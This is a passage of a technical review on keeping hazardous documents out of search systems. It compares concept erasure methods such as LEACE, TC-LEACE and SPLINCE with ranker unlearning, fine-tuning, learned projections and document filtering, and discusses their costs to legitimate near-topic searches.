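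## What happens to legitimate searches close to the hazardous topic?

Erasure is most likely to damage legitimate searches close to the hazardous topic, such as those on vaccines or pathogen surveillance. When nearly all the hazardous documents belong to one legitimate subject, an eraser can't hide the hazard across the whole library without distorting or removing the signal for that subject. The proof is solid, but the supporting experiments used image embeddings and classification tasks. There appears to be no published test of how erasure affects retrieval for these searches.

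### Why hazard and subject conflict

Suppose that after erasure, a linear score still averages 1 on benign biology papers and 0 on all other benign documents. If one benign document in ten is about biology, benign documents average 0.1 overall. Linear guardedness requires hazardous and benign documents to have equal means, so hazardous documents must also average 0.1. But every hazardous document is about biology, so a linear probe trained only on biology papers can separate the hazardous ones, which average 0.1, from the benign ones, which average 1.

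The only other way out is to lose the biology signal. If hazardous and benign biology papers both average m, and other benign documents average n, then equal means require

m = 0.1m + 0.9n

which is true only if m = n. The score then no longer distinguishes biology from anything else.

In a small example of what this can do to a search, each embedding has one number for biology and one for danger. Vaccine papers are at (1, 0), hazardous papers at (1, 1) and tax law at (0, 0). A few biosafety papers, about containing dangerous pathogens, are at (1, 0.5). The difference of means between hazardous and benign documents is about (0.9, 1), and mean projection removes that direction. The table shows dot products for a biosafety query at (1, 0.5), without renormalising. The last column shows an alternative that removes only (0, 1), the difference between hazardous and benign biology papers.

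| Document | Original score | Hazard erased across the library | Hazard erased within biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper | 1.50 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Biosafety paper | 1.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Vaccine paper | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Tax law | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Erasing the hazardous topic across the library pushes the hazardous paper down, but also ranks vaccine papers above the biosafety papers the searcher wanted. The biosafety paper's lead over tax law shrinks from 1.25 to 0.17. A real embedding has many other numbers that separate biosafety from vaccines, so erasure would bias rankings against documents that resemble the hazard, but wouldn't always put vaccine papers above biosafety papers.

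### The theorem

In November 2026, He and colleagues proved the general result for any two yes-or-no labels, here "biology" and "hazardous". Let β be the share of hazardous documents that are about biology minus the share of benign documents that are. In the example, β is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If β isn't zero and the embeddings are linearly guarded, no linear score can do both of these:

- have different averages for biology and non-biology
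- have the same average for hazardous and benign documents within each of those groups.

The proof starts with a score that averages g₁ on all biology and g₀ on everything else, regardless of hazard. Its hazardous and benign averages then differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Guardedness makes this difference zero, so g₁ = g₀. The theorem assumes that all four combinations of the labels occur. The example has no hazardous documents outside biology, but the same algebra applies.

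Stronger erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. He et al. also prove a version of the result for embeddings fully independent of the hazard label, which nonlinear erasers aim to produce. No score computed from such embeddings, linear or not, can carry information about biology while being independent of hazard within each group.

The theory also predicts which comparisons become less reliable. Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and biology is equally well separated from non-biology among hazardous and benign documents. Erasure then multiplies the separation between hazardous biology and benign non-biology by 1 − β. With β = 0.9, a score that ranked a hazardous biology paper above a tax document 95 percent of the time would do so only 57 percent of the time. He and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a hospital needs to recognise every patient with a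 disease. A search company might welcome it, since the documents that become hard to recognise as biology are the hazardous ones.

### Tests on faces and chest images

The more realistic of the paper's two tests used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The legitimate task was detecting a collapsed lung, and the label to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. About 88 percent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others, an imbalance close to that in the biology example. The figures below are AUROCs on new patients, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder. TC-LEACE is the task-conditional version of LEACE, which here equalises the means within each diagnosis.

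| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, same probe, only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, main attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

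LEACE lowered the linear probe's score by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. The second row is probably the better guide to legitimate searches, because it leaves out the images that correspond to hazardous documents. In that row, LEACE lowered the score by 0.078 and TC-LEACE by 0.032. The neural network's score fell little with either method, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still present. But a dense retriever's dot product is a linear score and can't use the information in that form.

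LEACE also left the tube detectable, with an AUROC of 0.771 for an attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis. This would not have shown up in a common check, which compares an attacker who lacks the diagnosis with guessing from the diagnosis alone. That attacker scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from guessing, so the embeddings would have seemed to add nothing.

The second test used the 85 pairs of face attributes mentioned earlier, of which smiling and high cheekbones were the most strongly associated (β = 0.684). Depending on the encoder, LEACE preserved 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the attacker's advantage over chance within groups. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between groups. For the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, and the average improvement over all 85 pairs didn't pass the study's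 planned significance test. Hazardous biology would be a case of very strong association, where TC-LEACE can help most.

These results all come from image embeddings and classification tasks, so they are weak evidence about search. The theorem also applies to text because it is about averages, but the sizes of the losses may differ.

### Erasing within the subject

TC-LEACE applies LEACE to a label with two columns, one for biology and one for everything else. In each column, a document in that group gets its hazard label minus the fraction of that group's documents that are hazardous, and any other document gets zero. The result is a single linear edit that removes at most two directions and doesn't need labels for new texts.

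If every hazardous document is about biology, only one column varies, so TC-LEACE removes one direction, the same one ordinary LEACE would remove if fitted on biology papers alone. The two methods differ only in the covariance they use to set how far each text moves. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit by drawing the harmless examples from papers in the same field.

Erasing the topic may suit an institute that publishes its embeddings, but it suits a search company badly. In the last column of the first table, the hazardous paper ties with the biosafety and vaccine papers, so a general biology query finds it as easily as the other two.

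The method also needs enough labelled examples in each group. In the X-ray test, one of the two directions was estimated from only about 100 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, although each embedding has 768 numbers. This is probably why TC-LEACE left slightly more information for a linear attacker to recover than LEACE did. When the team fitted both erasers on the same embeddings it released, the linear attacker scored lower after TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups) than after LEACE (0.564 and 0.530).

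### Protecting a chosen task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which lets the operator choose a label to protect, such as "biology". Like LEACE, SPLINCE removes the difference of means δ, but it also keeps the embedding's covariance with the protected label exactly the same. Among all linear edits that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the smallest average squared change. This works unless the protected label and the erased one point in the same direction.

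In the earlier two-number example, where δ is (2, 0), mean projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂) and LEACE sends it to (x₂, x₂). If the protected label's covariance with the embedding points along (1, 2), SPLINCE sends it to (x₂/2, x₂). The three results lie on different lines, but each depends only on x₂, so a linear classifier retrained on any of them can make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove that the predictions always match when training does not penalize large weights. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

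SPLINCE can help when the classifier is trained with a regularisation penalty or is not retrained after erasure. Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on biographies and on text embeddings from multilingual E5, an encoder from a family common in retrieval. In the E5 test, they erased information about which language an online comment was written in and preserved information about whether it was toxic. The more strongly language and toxicity were associated in the training data, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE on a test set where they were unrelated.

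A search engine is more like the case without retraining, since it takes dot products of whatever vectors it receives. The nearest evidence comes from language models whose final layer stayed fixed. The aim was to stop the models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype (a plumber is a man) while keeping real information about gender (a waitress is a woman). LEACE and SPLINCE both nearly removed the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 before erasure. This multiplier fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the multiplier from 15.7 to 24.3, so a model's behaviour can change even when a covariance is preserved.

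He and colleagues' theorem applies to SPLINCE too. SPLINCE keeps the biology signal, so if it also hides the hazard label across the library, hazardous papers must still be distinguishable from other biology papers. In the biology and danger example, every method that removes the direction (0.9, 1) leaves one number per paper, and all these methods give the same values: 1 for vaccine papers, 0.55 for biosafety papers and 0.1 for hazardous ones. Protecting biology changes where those points lie but not their order.

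With real embeddings, an operator could protect several labels at once, such as vaccines, surveillance and biosafety. That would preserve the average differences between these fields, but not necessarily the finer details that distinguish one vaccine paper from another. SPLINCE also moves the embeddings more than LEACE does, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort them. Nobody appears to have tried SPLINCE in a search engine.

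### Is benign loss unavoidable?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that erasing harmful concepts from a chat model without harming benign abilities is possible if the concepts are linear, but impossible in general. Neither claim holds as stated.

The linear half relies on LEACE's condition of zero covariance, which the paper describes as making the embedding independent of the label, but zero covariance only prevents linear predictors from recovering the label. LEACE also minimises how far the embeddings move on average. This doesn't guarantee that a particular benign subject survives, and He and colleagues' theorem shows that a subject associated with the hazard can't survive unchanged. In the paper's own experiments, LLaMA-3.1-8B solved only 7.3 percent of a set of school maths problems after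 a training-free linear edit called ACE, compared with 54.5 to 57.9 percent after the other methods. Poor tuning could explain such a large drop, but linear edits clearly aren't harmless by default.

The proof of the general theorem has an error. The theorem states that, among all erasers that make the output independent of the label, the one with the smallest average squared change maps every text to the same vector. If this were true, perfect nonlinear erasure would break search. The proof assumes that an output independent of the label must be constant for each value of the label, but independence only requires the outputs to have the same distribution for each value.

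An eraser can remove all information about whether a text is hazardous without making every embedding identical. Suppose each embedding is a pair of independent numbers (a, b), each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a text is hazardous when a is positive. Replacing (a, b) with (0, b) removes everything about the label but keeps b, which could be all the information needed to find a tax document. This is also better than sending every text to (0, 0), because the average squared change is 1 instead of 2.

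Other theoretical results also indicate that much of the information in an embedding can survive erasure. The bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* allows an erased embedding to keep all the information that the label doesn't account for. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) shows that an optimal label-independent representation is a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions, which is generally not a single point.

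A weaker version of the claim is true, because erasing the hazard also means removing information tied to it. Simai and colleagues illustrate this in a simulation with three underlying numbers, only one of which was related to the erased label. They trained their autoencoder at nine strengths of that relationship. At all nine, a neural network predicted the erased label no better than chance, and the two unrelated numbers stayed almost perfectly recoverable. The related number degraded gradually as the relationship grew stronger, though most of it survived at moderate strengths. If text embeddings behave the same way, tax searches would be safe, vaccine searches would get somewhat worse, and biosafety searches would suffer the most.

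### What a fair test needs

General benchmarks can hide this damage. Suppose 2 percent of a benchmark's queries are near the hazardous topic, and erasure lowers nDCG@10 by 0.20 on those queries without affecting the rest. That would be a serious loss for the people who ask them, but the benchmark's average would fall by only 0.004. A fair test therefore has to score near-topic queries separately, using researchers' real questions about vaccines, public health and biosafety, or about defensive security if the erased topic is cyberattacks.

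The test library matters as much as the queries, and it should contain the hazardous documents, the right answers and many similar benign papers. A vaccine query is easy if the only alternatives are news stories. *RARE* (2026), a framework for building retrieval tests in fields such as finance, law and patents, found larger drops in retrieval quality where documents resembled each other more. Similar papers can have such close scores that even a small edit to the embeddings changes which one comes first.

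The test also needs enough queries to detect small losses. If the change in nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries, a test with 300 queries can reliably detect an average loss of about 0.03, but one with 30 can reliably detect only losses of about 0.1 or more. The tester should keep these queries and their answers out of the data used to fit the eraser. Sorting the queries by how far they lie along the erased direction would also help, since the losses should grow with that distance.

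Existing safety studies don't test legitimate searches close to a hazardous topic. BehnamGhader and colleagues compare their malicious queries with Natural Questions and TriviaQA, both general trivia and fact-finding sets. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) comes closer. It pairs each of its 987 harmful questions with Wikipedia articles on the same subject that don't contain the answer, such as an article about blast walls for a question about bombs. These articles would make good near-topic documents, but the benchmark supplies them directly to a chatbot, so it doesn't test retrieval. It also measures benign ability with general questions, and only eight of its harmful questions concern biological weapons.

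A tester could build a first version from existing collections. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses two public ones: SciFact, with 300 queries and 5,183 scientific documents, and NFCorpus, with 323 queries and 3,633 health documents. Experts would have to pick out the queries closest to the hazard, and there may be too few. For defensive security, *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025) evaluates retrieval of cybersecurity documents, but its best model reaches an nDCG@10 of 0.986, which suggests the test is too easy to represent a collection with many similar documents. The tester would also have to add hazardous documents and similar benign ones to each collection, and ask specialists to judge which documents answer each query.

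## Do retraining the retriever or filtering documents work better?

Filtering works better than erasure for a search operator who knows which documents are hazardous, because a search can't return a document that isn't in the index. Filtering also leaves the vectors of vaccine and biosafety papers unchanged. Retraining can push chosen documents far down the rankings with little loss on ordinary queries, but most published tests measure this on the same examples the model trained on. None of the tests below concerned weapons biology.

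### Making a ranker forget

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data. *Neural Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) defined this task for neural rankers, which score how well a document answers a query. In query removal, the ranker must forget which documents answer chosen queries. In document removal, it must forget that chosen documents answer any query.

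Overlap makes this difficult. If two travel itineraries answer the same question about London and the owner of one withdraws it, the ranker has to forget that match and keep the other. Hou and colleagues call the matches to keep "entangled". A virology paper that answers both a dangerous question and a legitimate one would pose the same problem.

Their method, CoCoL, updates the ranker with two losses. Let f be the original ranker's score, g the updated ranker's score and m the lowest score that the original ranker gives any document for the query. The contrastive loss combines a match to forget, x, with an entangled match to keep, x′:

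max(0, (g(x) − m) / (g(x) + m)) + |(f(x′) − g(x′)) / (f(x′) + g(x′))|

If the unwanted document scores 20 and the lowest-scoring one scores 5, the first term is 15/25 = 0.6. It falls to zero once the unwanted document also scores 5. The second term grows if the entangled match's score rises or falls. The consistency loss applies that second term to relevant and irrelevant documents for unrelated queries. Both losses assume positive scores, so they would need adjusting for cosine scores, which can be negative.

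Hou and colleagues tested CoCoL on two public collections, MS MARCO and TREC CAR, with four rankers, one of which, BERTdot, is a dense retriever. The table shows BERTdot's results on MS MARCO after document removal covering a quarter of the relevant query–document pairs. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first matching document, so 1 means always first and 0.5 is equivalent to second place.

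| Method | Removed documents | Entangled matches | Unrelated training queries | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch without the removed pairs | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Reversing the training on the removed pairs | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| CoCoL | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Even after retraining from scratch, the ranker usually put a removed document near the top. A good ranker can match a query to a document it has never seen, so forgetting a document doesn't make it hard to find. The removed pairs were random, and leaving out a whole subject might weaken the ranker more. Still, dropping a hazardous topic from an encoder's retrieval training may not be enough to make the encoder poor at that topic.

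CoCoL's score of 0.51 for removed documents was deliberate. The aim was privacy, so the team stopped training when the removed documents ranked about as well as new ones. In further tests, CoCoL could also reach a lower target, set at half the retrained model's score on new queries. Performance on other queries stayed fairly stable, but reaching that target took longer than full retraining on most tasks.

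### Substituting other documents

The same team's follow-up, *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024), pushes documents down much further. It also puts a substitute in each vacated place, because a visible gap could draw attention to the removal and the next document in line might be a poor answer. For a document d and its substitute d*, the new method, CuRD, minimises

max(0, g(q, d) − low) + max(0, f(q, d) − g(q, d*))

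where "low" is, by default, the lowest original score among five or ten irrelevant documents. A third part of the loss preserves all other rankings.

CuRD was tested on 10 percent of the relevant pairs, with about 100 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. Averaged over four rankers and both collections, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.04 for removed documents, equivalent to 25th place, and 0.07 for removed queries. On new queries, CuRD scored 0.46, compared with 0.47 for full retraining, and took about 46 percent as long.

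Those are strong results, but the substitutes were random documents. The test shows that CuRD can put a chosen document in the vacated place, but it doesn't show that a searcher would find that document useful. An operator could choose safety guidance on the same subject instead of a random document.

Both methods make a ranker forget listed pairs, and Hou and colleagues measured forgetting on the same queries they used for unlearning. Nobody appears to have tested whether a ranker that forgets 1,000 hazardous pairs also does badly on a new hazardous question. An operator who has a list of hazardous documents can delete them. Unlearning is more relevant to a developer releasing an encoder, but that developer needs it to work for documents that aren't on any list.

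### Fine-tuning the embedder

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GTE-base, a dense retriever with 109 million parameters, to prefer one class of documents over another. Its main example was questions such as "Who is a famous singer?", which a document about a man or a woman could answer. The retriever was trained to place each question closer to documents about women than to those about men.

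To limit the damage to other searches, they either retrained only the last few layers or averaged the new weights with the old ones. Each training run took less than two hours on one graphics card. They measured bias as the share of top results about women minus the share about men. On a validation set with two documents of each kind per question, bias rose from −0.52 to as high as 1.00, meaning every top result was about a woman.

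For each of six chatbots, the team then picked the encoder that best cancelled that chatbot's bias. They tested these encoders on seven tasks from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks, and scored them with nDCG@1, which counts only the first result.

| Bias to correct | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoders | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.526 | 0.519–0.528 | 0.380–0.419 |
| Politics | 0.526 | 0.481–0.526 | 0.369–0.506 |

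Fine-tuning for gender had almost no effect on ordinary search, while projection seriously damaged it. But the projection did the opposite of erasing. It multiplied each query's component along the embedding of the word "female" or "republican" by up to 3, whereas erasure would have multiplied it by 0. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning works better than erasure.

The task was also easier than suppressing a hazardous topic. Documents about men and women could answer the questions equally well, so the encoder only had to change which it ranked higher. There may be no safe document that answers a request for a dangerous protocol. Duan and colleagues tested a linear adaptation of this method that strongly suppressed its targets, but fine-tuning itself still needs a test on a hazardous topic.

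Fine-tuning a retriever requires access to the encoder's weights, and the operator then has to embed the whole library again. An operator who keeps the old weights and index can easily undo the change. If the developer releases the new weights, anyone with suitable examples can try to reverse the fine-tuning with further training.

### Projections for misleading documents

A learned projection changes the vectors without retraining the encoder. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (Karim, 2026) used one to keep misleading near-copies out of search results. For example, if a query states that adults take 500 mg of metformin twice a day, the search should return a paraphrase with the correct dose, not a near-copy that says 5,000 mg.

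The projection turns each 1,024-number embedding from E5-large-v2 into 11 or 32 numbers. For a statement A, its near-copy B and its paraphrase C, training reduces

max(0, cos(A, B) − cos(A, C) + margin)

along with a penalty for changing the similarities between other texts. The table gives the percentage of queries with each kind of document in the top ten, before and after projection, with about 100,000 documents per collection.

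| Subject | Misleading near-copy | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 81.6 → 0 | 67.2 → 98.3 |
| Medicine | 99.7 → 0 | 98.7 → 97.0 |
| Patents | 99.7 → 0 | 96.0 → 95.7 |
| Finance | 98.7 → 0 | 100 → 92.7 |

Random projections to the same lengths left the near-copy in the top ten for at least half of the queries, so the improvement came from training. This result shows that a linear edit can separate texts that an encoder embeds almost identically. An operator would need to make similarly fine distinctions between dangerous and legitimate virology.

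But each projection had trained on these same cases, roughly 300 per subject, and even the smaller one has 11,264 trainable parameters. When Karim reworded 194 legal queries, only one near-copy reached the top ten, but the correct paraphrase appeared for only 79 percent of the queries. A projection trained on one subject and applied to another left 30 to 85 percent of the near-copies in the top ten.

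The queries were all about the trained cases, so the results don't show what happens to other searches. Those would probably get much worse, because this method removes at least 97 percent of the dimensions, far more than most encoders could lose in Takeshita and colleagues' tests. Karim proposes a separate small index for each purpose, which avoids that problem but wouldn't suit a general library. Karim's company sells software for searching these indexes faster.

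### Image and text retrievers

Some of the closest analogues to a safety-trained document retriever are models that match images with captions. Safe-CLIP is a version of the image–text model CLIP fine-tuned to place unsafe images and captions close to safe ones. An unsafe query then tends to retrieve a safe image, much as CuRD replaces a removed document with a substitute.

*CMCT-G* (2026) instead pushes unwanted pairs apart. With v as an image's embedding and t as its caption's, training minimises

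retention loss − λ × average of (1 − cos(v, t))

where the average covers the pairs to forget and λ sets how strongly to separate them. The retention loss keeps other images close to their own captions. Separating an image from one caption doesn't guarantee that a differently worded query won't find it.

For small sets of unwanted pairs, *CMCT-G* trains only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. An operator can easily switch the adapter off, but so can anyone who downloads it as a separate file.

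### Filtering documents and queries

A document filter checks a label or a user's permissions, not the vector. The system can search only the permitted documents, or search everything and drop the forbidden results. Dropping results after the search can leave too few unless the system fetches extra ones. Unlike erasure, both approaches also work with keyword search and rerankers.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes approved source lists, origin labels and filtering at search time among the defences for retrieval systems. Natanzi and Tang also point out that a system with a safe language model can still leak private information if users can retrieve documents they shouldn't see. Access control addresses this directly, and lets a biosafety researcher keep using a paper that other users can't open.

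Deletion is the simplest filter, and it works reliably. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five vector search systems in 270 trials. Each had been the first result for its query, and none appeared in the top 40 afterwards.

Deleting the target record moved the average embedding of the top five results more than deleting a similar record did. The paper argues from this that deleted records leave traces. But the target was always in the top five and the similar record never was, so deleting the target had to change the top five even if it left no trace in the index. Someone who saved the earlier results could notice that a document was missing, but couldn't retrieve it.

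Filtering's main weakness is that it needs labels. If an operator correctly labels 95 percent of hazardous documents, and ten documents describe the same technique, the chance that at least one of them stays searchable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, assuming labelling errors are independent. A probe may also flag about ten harmless documents for every hazardous one, so sending flagged documents for review, or restricting them in the meantime, disrupts legitimate users less than deleting them all.

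Documents that mix useful and dangerous material are also hard to filter. A long review of vaccine research might contain one dangerous paragraph. Removing the whole review loses useful material, while removing only that paragraph from the index doesn't help if search results still link to the full text. The operator would have to edit the document or restrict access to it.

Filters also work only where the operator controls the search. Someone who downloads an encoder and indexes their own documents won't have the filter, and someone who steals an index can ignore it. If hazard labels are stored beside the vectors, a thief could use them to find the hazardous documents. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping restricted documents in a separate index with its own access controls.

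A system can also filter queries. *CURaTE* (2026) trains a sentence encoder to recognise prompts that resemble material a chatbot has been asked to forget, even when paraphrased, so that the chatbot can refuse them. It accepts new requests to forget material without further training. A search engine could use the same design without changing its index, but a user could still try to disguise a hazardous query as a harmless one.

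The methods differ in what an operator needs and how easily the operator can undo them.

| Method | What the operator needs | Suppression | Effect on ordinary search | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE on queries | Query vectors and labelled examples | Weak | Usually small | Switch it off |
| Unlearning or fine-tuning | Encoder weights, examples and a rebuilt index | Strong on trained examples | Small in the best tests | Restore the old encoder and index |
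| Learned projection | Vectors and listed cases | Complete on trained cases | Unknown | Restore the original vectors |
| Document filter | Document labels and control of the search | Complete for labelled documents | None, apart from false alarms | Change the labels or permissions |

### When erasure is the remaining option

The case for erasure is stronger when an institute shares vectors without their text, for example so that other researchers can map how scientific fields change. Permissions no longer apply once the vectors are public, and the institute can't retrain the encoder if it used a hosted one. LEACE needs only the vectors and some labelled examples.

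The institute should still leave out the vectors of known hazardous documents if the recipients can do without them. Erasure is useful for the vectors that remain, including those of hazardous documents that nobody has labelled. It can also weaken the topic signal in a partly hazardous document without discarding the rest of the vector. Sharing that vector doesn't directly expose the dangerous paragraph, because the recipients don't get the text.

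Recipients who have the same encoder may still be able to reconstruct some of that text, and a nonlinear probe may recover the label. If either would be dangerous, the institute should share the vectors only with people it trusts, or not at all.
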